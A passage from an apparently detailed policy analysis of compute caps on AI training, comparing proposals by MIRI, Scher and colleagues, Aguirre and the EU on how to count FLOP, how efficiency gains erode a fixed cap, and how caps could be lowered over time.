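MIRI's reasoning contains two replies. The first is that a new model will be more capable than an old one trained with the same compute, because algorithms and data have improved. The second is that tests of existing models are unreliable and may miss abilities that better prompting or further training would reveal. The first reply is a persuasive argument against permitting all models of a certain size, but a weaker one against letting developers repeat, at that size, the methods that produced the tolerable models. The draft treaty already includes a list of approved training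 methods, and inspectors would check every run above 10²² against it. If inspectors can enforce that list, a regulator could permit larger runs that use only old methods, and the cap would forbid fewer harmless models. If they cannot, this exception would be unsafe, but so would much of the draft's plan for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Under the draft, the technical body could authorise runs above the limit for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. These exceptions would make a low limit less restrictive for specialised models, though not for general ones.

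Both proposals set their figures relative to existing models rather than from an estimate of the dangerous level. MIRI goes below those models for safety, while Aguirre goes above them. Each figure is based on what published models have done so far and a judgement about whether setting the cap too high or too low would be the worse mistake. The lower starting point is easier to defend for a regulator that fears an irreversible catastrophe and has no other strong rules in place, provided the cap permits old methods at tolerable sizes. A level nearer the current frontier makes more sense for a regulator that mainly wants to prevent a sudden leap and has licensing and liability rules to deal with everything below the cap.

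### Checking the number against the hardware

The last step is to check whether inspectors could enforce the level and whether it would catch people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so a hobbyist would not cross the monitoring line by accident. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars, which is far more than most individuals could afford but feasible for a small company or a university laboratory.

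Another way to measure a threshold's reach is to count the models above it. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, the level the European Commission uses as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and another 126 that might qualify. MIRI's monitoring threshold is ten times lower, so inspectors would probably have to approve many more training runs than the few that make the news each year.

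MIRI acknowledges that higher limits are easier to monitor but says it gave this little weight. It also concedes inspectors probably could not reliably find groups of only 16 chips. Instead, it relies partly on how long a training run on so few chips would take. Sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and someone might notice a run that long.

The 730 days depend on an assumption about speed. The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. At that rate, the total is:

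16 chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 730 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

In FP16, then, the chips would have to run at almost exactly their full rated speed, without a break, for two years. Real training runs fall well short of that speed. The run would take four years at half the rated speed, and about five at the 40% assumed in the earlier estimate.

Scher and colleagues instead get two years by assuming that the developer uses FP8, a format with only 8 bits per number, and achieves half the chip's rated speed in that format. An H100 is rated about twice as fast in FP8. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Both calculations are sound, but the regulator should plan around the shorter time, because anyone trying to break the limit would choose the faster format. Faster chips would not shorten it further, because the draft limits the total speed of unmonitored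 chips, not their number.

### Deciding what counts

Under a binding cap, developers would have good reason to build right up to the limit, so a modest difference in how compute is counted could decide whether a model was lawful. Heim thought the lack of a standard counting method was not critical, because each new generation of frontier models uses roughly ten times as much compute as the last, so a small error will rarely matter. But he was writing about thresholds that trigger further checks.

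Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the count should include all the compute a developer uses to develop the finished system. Others would count less, as the table shows.

| Activity | Heim | Aguirre | Casper and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | No | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
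| Training a larger "teacher" model | No | Yes | Yes, unless it was already free and open | Not stated |
| Failed experiments | No | Not if a person discarded them | Yes | Large automated searches only |

No government has applied any of these rules to a binding cap, so the arguments for each are untested. Part of the disagreement goes away once the regulator decides what it is limiting. A per-run ceiling is meant to limit what one model can do, so it should count all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including compute someone else used years earlier. A total budget limits how much training happens in a period, so it should count each operation once, when a developer performs it. If one teacher model helps to train ten smaller models, a ceiling could count the teacher's compute towards each of the ten, but a budget that did this would count the same compute ten times.

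**Fine-tuning.** Heim would exclude fine-tuning because customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and reporting every version would be a burden. He would set a lower limit on pre-training to allow for the capability that fine-tuning adds. This was reasonable when post-training was a small and fairly predictable addition. It works poorly for developers that now use about as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, because a cap on pre-training alone would leave much of their training uncapped.

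European law counts the compute used for fine-tuning, but most of those who fine-tune models don't take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on those duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A cap could not safely copy this rule unchanged. A second company could add 2 × 10²³ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²³, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁴, without reaching the one-third mark. Several smaller modifications could add up in the same way. The remedy would be to keep a running total for each model across all the companies that train it, perhaps with an exemption for very small changes.

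Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate the model's attempts at a task and to train the model on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best fifth of them. The attempts take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP and the training takes 8.4 × 10²². This run would fall below MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ if the rule counted only the training, but counting the attempts as well would bring the total to 2.24 × 10²³, more than twice the limit. The draft's definition covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. It would probably include the attempts, but it would be better to say so explicitly.

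**Failed experiments.** Developers train many models that they never release. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that total compute during development is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. For example, about 63% of the compute used for BLOOM, an open language model, went on smaller versions. At the median, a final run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP implies a total of about 1.3 × 10²⁴, which would exceed a limit of 10²⁴ if experiments counted towards it.

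A budget would count failed experiments, because they use up compute just as successful ones do. It is harder to decide whether a ceiling should count them. Aguirre would count every computation that could have changed the model's output, tracing back through its training and data until he reached a point where a person had made a significant contribution. If a person looks at several trained models and discards most of them, the discarded ones do not count. Casper and colleagues would count them, since leaving them out would let developers omit a large part of their work from the total. Aguirre's rule fits the purpose of a ceiling better, because a discarded model adds nothing directly to the parameters of the one that is kept. But his rule exempts discarded models only when a person made the choice. As developers hand more of this selection to software, fewer experiments would qualify for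 the exemption, and it would become harder to tell which ones do.

### When the teacher decides the result

The rules for what counts towards the cap matter most when one model helps to train another. In distillation, a "student" model acquires some of the abilities of a larger "teacher" with much less compute, by training on its outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek produced partly by distilling its R1 model. The widely quoted budget of $6 million for V3 leaves out the compute used to train R1.

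This example uses invented models and MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher is the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It generates a trillion tokens of text, which takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The student has 8 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, including the teacher's text. Its training takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

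| What the rule counts | Total | Lawful under 10²⁴? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Student's training and the teacher's writing | 8.6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | No |

The student's parameters and abilities are identical in all three rows. Aguirre's rule counts the last total, which makes the model unlawful. Under the rule proposed by Casper and colleagues, the last total also applies if the developer trained the teacher itself. If another company had already released the teacher for anyone to download, the second total applies and the model is lawful.

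Casper and colleagues would exempt open models because records of how they were made are often patchy and anyone can already build on them without effort. They would still consider counting a model that the developer itself had released within about the previous six months, so that a company could not publish a half-finished model to remove it from its own total. This is a sensible compromise for a threshold that decides which companies to examine. It is harder to justify for a ceiling meant to restrain capability, because a new model can learn as much from an exempt model as from one that counts towards the ceiling.

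Counting every teacher's training compute in full would put any student of the 70-billion-parameter model over 10²⁴ FLOP, even a tiny one that could only sort emails. People could still lawfully use the teacher but could not train a much weaker model on its answers. A regulator could avoid this by counting the teacher only when the student's own training passes some lower level, such as MIRI's monitoring line of 10²² FLOP. This suggestion is based on the example, and none of the proposals includes it.

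Even if nobody disputes how to count the teacher's training, the result can depend on how a rule counts synthetic data. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the EU includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in its total. But a developer may generate far more text than it keeps. If the teacher in the example had written three trillion tokens and the developer had kept one trillion, generating all three trillion would have taken 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Adding the student's training brings the total to 1.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the limit. A rule that counted only the text the developer kept would leave the model below the limit. Counting everything generated is easier to check against chip records, and it avoids arguments about which discarded text influenced the rest.

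The draft by Scher and colleagues does not settle whether a teacher model's compute counts towards its student's total. Inspectors would receive all the training data and code for a run of this size and could refuse to approve the student's training. But a developer would have to wait for their decision to learn whether its plan was lawful, which gives up one of the main advantages of measuring compute.

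### Arithmetic, estimates and records

A regulator must also define a single operation. Developers increasingly train in formats with fewer bits per number, which let a chip perform more operations each second. If the rule counted each of these operations as less than one, a developer could do more training under the same cap. Scher and colleagues count either the operations actually performed or the equivalent number in FP16, whichever is higher. Their draft does not specify how to convert between formats. If the conversion follows the number of bits, as the draft's measure of chip speed does, 10²⁴ operations in FP8 would equal 5 × 10²³ in FP16 but still count as 10²⁴, so using the lower-precision format would not reduce the total. The same number of operations in a 32-bit format would count as 2 × 10²⁴. Heim recommends that laws refer to "operations", so that a developer could not avoid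 the cap by switching from floating-point numbers to integers.

Some of the figures will be estimates, because a developer that buys answers from another company's private model cannot know how much compute went into that model. Casper and colleagues would let the developer make a reasonable estimate from the market price of compute, and would add a separate limit on spending in case that estimate is wrong. Invoices are easier to audit than another company's compute. Spending and compute can diverge, however, since text written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-written text can be cheap and use a great deal. Under a binding cap, the regulator would also need to decide who bears the uncertainty. It could assign a deliberately high figure to any model whose training compute is unknown, and replace it when the seller supplies an audited one. Sellers whose customers were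 close to the cap would then have a reason to supply the audited figure.

Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering images of child abuse from the training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Because developers may label ordinary improvements as safety work, they would require a justification that an auditor can check. They would also have developers submit an itemised account of data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing, with the calculation for each item and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. For a cap, a developer would need to file a first version using planned figures before training starts and correct it as the run proceeds, because an account filed only at the end would come too late to prevent an unlawful model from being trained.

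## How capabilities grow while training compute stays fixed

Even a perfect FLOP count measures only how much computation a developer used. Developers get more capability from each operation every year, so a fixed cap permits more capable models over time.

Researchers describe this growth using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Suppose a developer can reach a given level of performance next year with a third of the compute it needs today. With this year as the base, the efficiency gain is 3, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP next year counts as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence, calls the gain "software progress" because better data may account for more of it than better algorithms.

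### Sources of gain that the count misses

A better algorithm lets a model learn more from the same number of operations. The largest known gain came from the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier designs processed text one token at a time, whereas a Transformer processes all the tokens in parallel and learns how each relates to the others. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) estimates from the original results that the Transformer matched earlier translation models with 20 to 50 times less compute.

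Later refinements have brought much smaller gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested them one at a time on a small Transformer and found that most improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together, including the gain from moving to the Transformer, predicted a total factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Some well-known improvements save time without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, for example, rearranges a calculation so that chips finish it sooner, which would allow more training under a limit on hardware but not under a cap on FLOP.

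Better data lets a model learn more from each token. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment comparing the gains from better data and better model designs. The experimenters took one published design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, while better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both cut it by a factor of 15, or about 1.57 a year. The experimenters suspect that better data helps large models less, because they are harmed less by poor text and need more text than strict filtering leaves.

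Distillation from a stronger model can save much more compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This looks like an efficiency gain only if the rule doesn't count the teacher's compute. New York's law on frontier models, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers models distilled from those above its thresholds, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*.

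A cap may count post-training FLOP, but these can add far more capability than the same number of pre-training FLOP. Epoch AI's review lists individual techniques with gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times the training compute. It gives about 10 times for early reasoning models, based on science and mathematics tests. These models learn in post-training to work through a problem before answering. SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. If this is right, a cap that counted only pre-training would not have limited any of that improvement.

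A trained model can also perform better if it uses more compute to answer, either by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and picking the best. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a 1,000-token answer from the earlier 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each take a thousand times as much, and none of it counts towards a cap on training. Ansari gives an illustrative example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ in one that reasons or samples at length. The closest measured figure to this hundredfold reduction is the tenfold gain from reasoning models, which depends on both their training and their longer answers.

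Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a task in repeated steps. With scaffolding, a model that could otherwise only write a computer program can also run it, read the error message and try again, without any more training compute. The 5-to-30 range above is also the closest available estimate of scaffolding's effect, because the 2023 survey behind it covered tools and scaffolding along with other enhancements.

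Finally, AI systems may find new efficiencies themselves, for instance by testing many mixtures of training data. Epoch AI explains that researchers model the returns to research with a number, r, where doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples, and if r is 0.5, it rises by about 41%. With r above 1, AI systems doing this research could improve AI faster and faster, while below 1 the process would fade. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1, and Epoch AI thinks essentially all of them rest on faulty assumptions, so this gain has not yet been reliably measured. A cap on training compute could count the experiments these systems run, but not the inference compute used to run the systems themselves.

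### Why the estimates differ

Researchers infer efficiency from the training compute, test results and release dates of existing models. The data are limited, because developers often keep their compute secret and most tests become too easy within a few years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard early estimate. It covers more than 200 results on two text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023, and finds that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)), usually rounded to 3. The study's interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. It covered only pre-training and ended before reasoning models appeared, so it is now mainly of historical interest. One of the researchers has since conceded, in Epoch AI's review, that the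 method wrongly treats all developers as equally efficient at any one time, and that the true rate could be much faster or slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of:

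annual efficiency gain = e^(Δb / k)

Their central values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give an annual gain of about 6×. They took k from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open models, because each generation applied one set of methods at several sizes. The three generations implied annual gains of 5×, 4× and 20×, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1× (no gain) to 50×. The result is sensitive to k because a low k means that extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain most of the progress.

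A more direct estimate from the same study is that capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year with training compute held fixed, compared with 0.55 points a year for the best models overall. On these central figures, freezing the size of the largest training runs would leave slightly more than half of the growth in capability, if methods kept improving at the same pace.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates. It puts catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has, at a factor of 16 to 60 a year. For each level of capability, the analysis tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate across levels is 16, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement is 60. For the following year, the analyst forecast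 a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

MIRI's figures include post-training, which helps explain why they are so much higher than 3. Some of the difference may also come from developers tuning models to do well on tests without making them equally good at real work. Even similar estimates may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that of three well-known figures near 3 or 4 times a year, two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a model. Epoch AI's best guess for training, including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

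### What happens to a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a government sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run and never changes it. The table applies the published rates to that ceiling and gives the results in FLOP of base-year effective compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the rate | After one year | After two years | Time until the cap is ten times looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 years |
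| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 10 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 7 months |

If training efficiency grew threefold each year, a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would after two years still be stricter in effect than a base-year cap at the European threshold of 10²⁵. With 16-fold annual growth it would be 26 times looser than a cap at that threshold, and with 60-fold growth it would be looser than Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷. Inspectors would see no change, because every lawful run would still use less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

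The catch-up rates may not apply for the whole two years. Many existing models used more training compute than a cap of 10²⁴ would allow, so developers would at first be catching up with capabilities that already exist, often by training on the output of larger models (distillation). Epoch AI notes that distillation lowers the compute needed to match the larger model but does not by itself produce higher capabilities. Once capped models had matched the best existing ones, developers would have no stronger model to learn from, and progress would probably slow. A regulator should therefore expect the cap's effect to erode quickly if the cap is well below the frontier, and somewhat more slowly if it is at the frontier.

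### Gains that appear only at large scale

The table is also based on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every run, large or small. Gundlach and colleagues found that the saving grew with the level of accuracy when they compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

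They then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of text cut it by another factor of 3.7, because earlier models had been trained on too little text for their size. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6. Together, these changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, compared with roughly 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. These are extrapolations from models with no more than 30 million parameters, so the large figures are much less certain than the small ones.

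If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, part of the efficiency growth in past estimates came from using the same algorithms in ever larger runs. They calculate that a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year simply because models grow. A fixed compute cap would end that growth once developers reached it. The changes that did not depend on scale improved efficiency 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or only about 9% a year. That rate would be far too low as a forecast under a cap, since it leaves out better data, post-training and any new architecture.

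A low cap would also make some discoveries harder. Sanderson and colleagues found that the methods they had classed as dependent on compute made their smallest models worse, and that this disadvantage disappeared only as the models grew. A researcher who could train only small models might reject such a method. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by members of the same team, states that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and confirm.

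But MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is nearly 80 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated the 3,360-fold gain, so developers under the cap would keep all of that gain. They would lose only the methods whose advantage appears in runs larger than the cap allows, and nobody knows how many of those remain to be found. A cap near 10¹⁹ FLOP would be much more likely to slow algorithmic progress, but it would also forbid almost every useful language model.

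### Whether progress would slow under a cap

A cap would limit the experiments that researchers use to find better methods, but it would also give developers more reason to look for them, since they could no longer improve a model by training it with more compute.

A total compute budget should slow research more than a per-run ceiling. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, a developer could run any number of experiments below that size. Under a total budget, each experiment would use up allowances that the developer could otherwise sell or use for a final run.

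*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined how much compute researchers had needed for 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible if each research group had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or to eight H100 chips. A quarter of them needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/25,000 of MIRI's ceiling. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

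These figures understate the compute researchers used because they omit failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale. They also cover only pre-training methods in models whose developers published the details. Among innovations that use a significant amount of compute, the total required has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. By then, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on each group's total experiments could slow progress. A limit on each run would do much less, because researchers could split the same total among many smaller runs. They would also adapt to scarcity by stopping unpromising experiments sooner and looking for ideas that work at small scale.

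It is easier to predict that a cap would reward efficiency than to predict how large the reward would be. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that even a regulatory threshold may steer developers towards designs that use fewer FLOP. A binding cap would create a stronger incentive to do this, because a developer at the limit would have few other lawful ways to build a better model.

### DeepSeek as evidence

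DeepSeek is the usual example of efficiency under scarcity. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Bornstein and Bedi argue that this gave Chinese developers a strong incentive to use limited compute more efficiently. DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each token, and compressed the information that the model keeps in memory.

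Sanderson and colleagues report that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a weaker version of the H100. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 11 times as many chip-hours, 30.8 million on H100s, and performed about as well or worse. This shows that a developer with restricted hardware can still produce a model close to the frontier.

The DeepSeek case is much weaker evidence that the restrictions caused the efficiency. The two companies being compared differ in many ways, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. Much of its method came from elsewhere. Of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed only five, and he suspects even this share is too high because companies tend to cite their own work. Some people doubt the reported training time, which also leaves out the training of R1, the DeepSeek model from which V3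 partly learned.

Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money, but bans on advanced chips. His remark is consistent with the restrictions having both slowed DeepSeek and made it more efficient.

Export controls also left American companies free to train larger models, and Chinese developers could study those models and learn from their outputs. If a cap restrained everyone, there would be no uncapped developer ahead of the rest to show which methods work. DeepSeek's progress is therefore better evidence of how fast developers can catch up under a limit than of how fast they can advance when all of them face one.

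### Whether compute still predicts capability

The AI researcher Sara Hooker objects more broadly that compute thresholds are shortsighted. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Thresholds also don't account for the capability a model can gain after training from the way people use it. All the gains described above support her point that the relationship is not stable, because each changes what a given number of FLOP can produce.

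MIRI accepts that compute is only a rough measure of capability, but argues that it is a better one when a government restricts progress in algorithms, as MIRI's draft treaty would. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues offers limited support for this. They expected capability to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute within each generation of Llama models, where methods and data stayed the same, and they used that relationship to estimate k. But each generation contained only four models, and the slopes differed by a factor of about 1.7.

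The reply is persuasive for two models that use the same methods, because the one with more compute will usually be more capable. But a fixed cap implicitly compares models from different years, such as 2026 and 2029, and the reply does not help a regulator do that. It also does not answer Hooker's point about inference, because people could keep improving the tools and scaffolding around an old model even if training methods stayed the same. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by limiting a model's measured prediction error instead of its compute, though that has its own difficulties.

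### Restricting research on algorithms

If compute predicts capability only while algorithms stay the same, a government that wants a lasting cap has a reason to legally restrict research that improves them. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that as algorithms become more efficient, developers may be able to train dangerous models below the cap, so the government has to lower it. They may also be able to train them on groups of chips too small for anyone to monitor, which lowering the cap does not solve. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably become unworkable. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

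He would aim these restrictions at research that makes AI more capable in general, and at ways to spread a training run across many small sites. Governments might keep track of the relevant researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier now, so other countries might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme.

Barnett himself describes several ways this could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes, and a country with no such programme would struggle to prove that it had none. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, keeping track of human researchers would achieve much less.

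Restrictions that work also face objections. They would delay the benefits of better AI along with the risks, which Barnett acknowledged in 2025 but thought was justified by safer development. Many countries protect the freedom to publish scientific work, so a ban on developing or sharing ideas would face legal and political resistance that a limit on chips would not. It would also be hard to decide what to ban. If most gains in pre-training come from better data, as the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment suggests for small models, a useful ban would have to cover ordinary work such as filtering web pages.

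Controlling which methods developers use in large runs seems more practical than controlling what researchers study, because inspectors would already be examining those runs. MIRI's list of approved methods takes this approach. Researchers could still look for better algorithms, but developers could not lawfully use them in a monitored run. The list would not cover inference, scaffolding, or runs too small to be monitored. A government unwilling to restrict either research or methods could instead lower the cap on a schedule, but it would need a reasonable estimate of how fast efficiency is improving.

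## Raising or lowering the cap over time

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, so if a legislature sets a cap and never changes it, the cap in effect loosens. To keep the limit equally strict, someone has to lower the cap, and the law has to specify who does so, on what evidence and how quickly.

### Holding effective compute constant

A regulator can keep the cap equally strict by dividing it each year by that year's gain in efficiency:

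next cap = present cap ÷ yearly efficiency gain

The table starts from a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and uses the central estimates from the 2024 and 2025 studies by Ho and colleagues.

| | Gain of 3× a year | Gain of 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cap | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
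| Time until the cap reaches 10²² | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

Nobody knows very precisely how much training methods improve each year, and errors compound. If the law divides the cap by 3 each year while methods improve sixfold, the cap is eight times looser than intended after three years. If methods improve only 1.57-fold a year, the rate measured in small models, the cap is seven times stricter than intended after the same period.

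Yearly cuts also give developers a reason to rush training runs before each cut. A regulator could avoid large drops by lowering the cap a little each month. Monthly cuts of just under 9% compound to a threefold reduction over a year, and cuts of about 14% to a sixfold reduction.

### A schedule, a formula or an agency

A legislature can write a schedule of cuts into the law. This requires only one forecast of efficiency, made at the start, and each cut then takes effect on its date without a further decision. Companies will lobby hard while legislators draft the law, but afterwards they can stop a cut only by getting the law changed.

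A schedule works poorly when progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the average rate. A schedule written just before such a discovery would fall two years behind almost at once.

A formula replaces the forecast with a measurement. For example, an independent laboratory could train a reference model each year with the best methods available and record how much compute it needs to reach a fixed set of test scores. If that took 10²² FLOP last year and 2.5 × 10²¹ this year, the gain is 4, and a cap of 10²⁵ falls to 2.5 × 10²⁴. (The figures are invented, and so is the procedure.)

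The laboratory would need to know developers' current methods, which developers usually keep secret. The cap would give them another reason for secrecy, because a developer that hid an improvement could keep using it under a higher cap, so the measured gain would tend to be too low. Measurement also takes time. If each cut reflects the previous year's progress, the cap stays a year behind. At threefold annual growth, that makes it three times too loose unless the first level allowed for the delay.

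Companies could also stall a formula by disputing the tests. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues gave a range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain, so lobbyists on any side could find a defensible number. A legislature could limit the effect of these disputes by setting bounds, such as requiring the cap to fall each year by a factor of at least two and at most ten.

An agency can consider evidence that a formula leaves out, such as accidents, whistleblower reports, confidential test results and a new method that no published model yet uses. It can act within days if the law allows. But every decision gives companies another chance to lobby, sue or withhold information, and those that want a looser cap benefit from delay even if they don't win the argument. A six-month delay makes the cap 73% looser in effect at threefold yearly growth, and about 145% looser at sixfold growth.

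Combining the three methods can offset the weaknesses of each. The cap could fall on a schedule by default, with a yearly measurement to correct the rate within fixed bounds and an agency able to make an emergency cut. Nobody has tried this with training compute. Its main advantage is that the cap would keep falling roughly in line with efficiency gains even if officials disagreed or did nothing.

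### How the EU and MIRI would change their numbers

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold to reflect technical developments, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require a new statute. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can block the change but not rewrite it. They have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

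The EU AI Act's threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP in the official text with amendments to July 2026, almost two years after the law entered into force. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model trained at the threshold in mid-2026 would match one trained with nearly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the methods of mid-2024. The unchanged number matters less in the EU than it would under a cap enforced by compute alone, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model as capable as those above it.

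The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows faster changes. The Director-General, who heads the technical body the treaty would create, can change the compute thresholds immediately when waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the approval of an Executive Council. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change. Amending the treaty's main text requires consensus on the council. No government has adopted the draft, so nobody has used these powers.

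Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But the same rule lets a single country block tighter limits. If China or the United States objected to an emergency cut, the old limit would return after 30 days even if most experts thought it too high. The draft restricts research to try to stop efficiency from improving. If that worked, a deadlock would do little harm, but Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may continue, which would let developers train more capable models under the same limit.

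One remedy would be to keep an emergency cut in force until the council agreed to reverse it. But this would give a single official a lot of power, and the two governments might refuse to sign. A narrower version could make a cut permanent only up to the measured gain in efficiency. Any deeper cut would still need the council's approval.

The draft also calls for a review conference every three years. In that time, efficiency would grow 27-fold at the lower rate in the table and 216-fold at the higher one. Scher and colleagues chose three years because AI changes quickly, and they say the interval may need to be shorter. They note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been amended and has adapted through conferences every five years. A numerical limit on compute couldn't go unamended for that long unless the research restrictions worked very well.

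### Why raising the cap differs from lowering it

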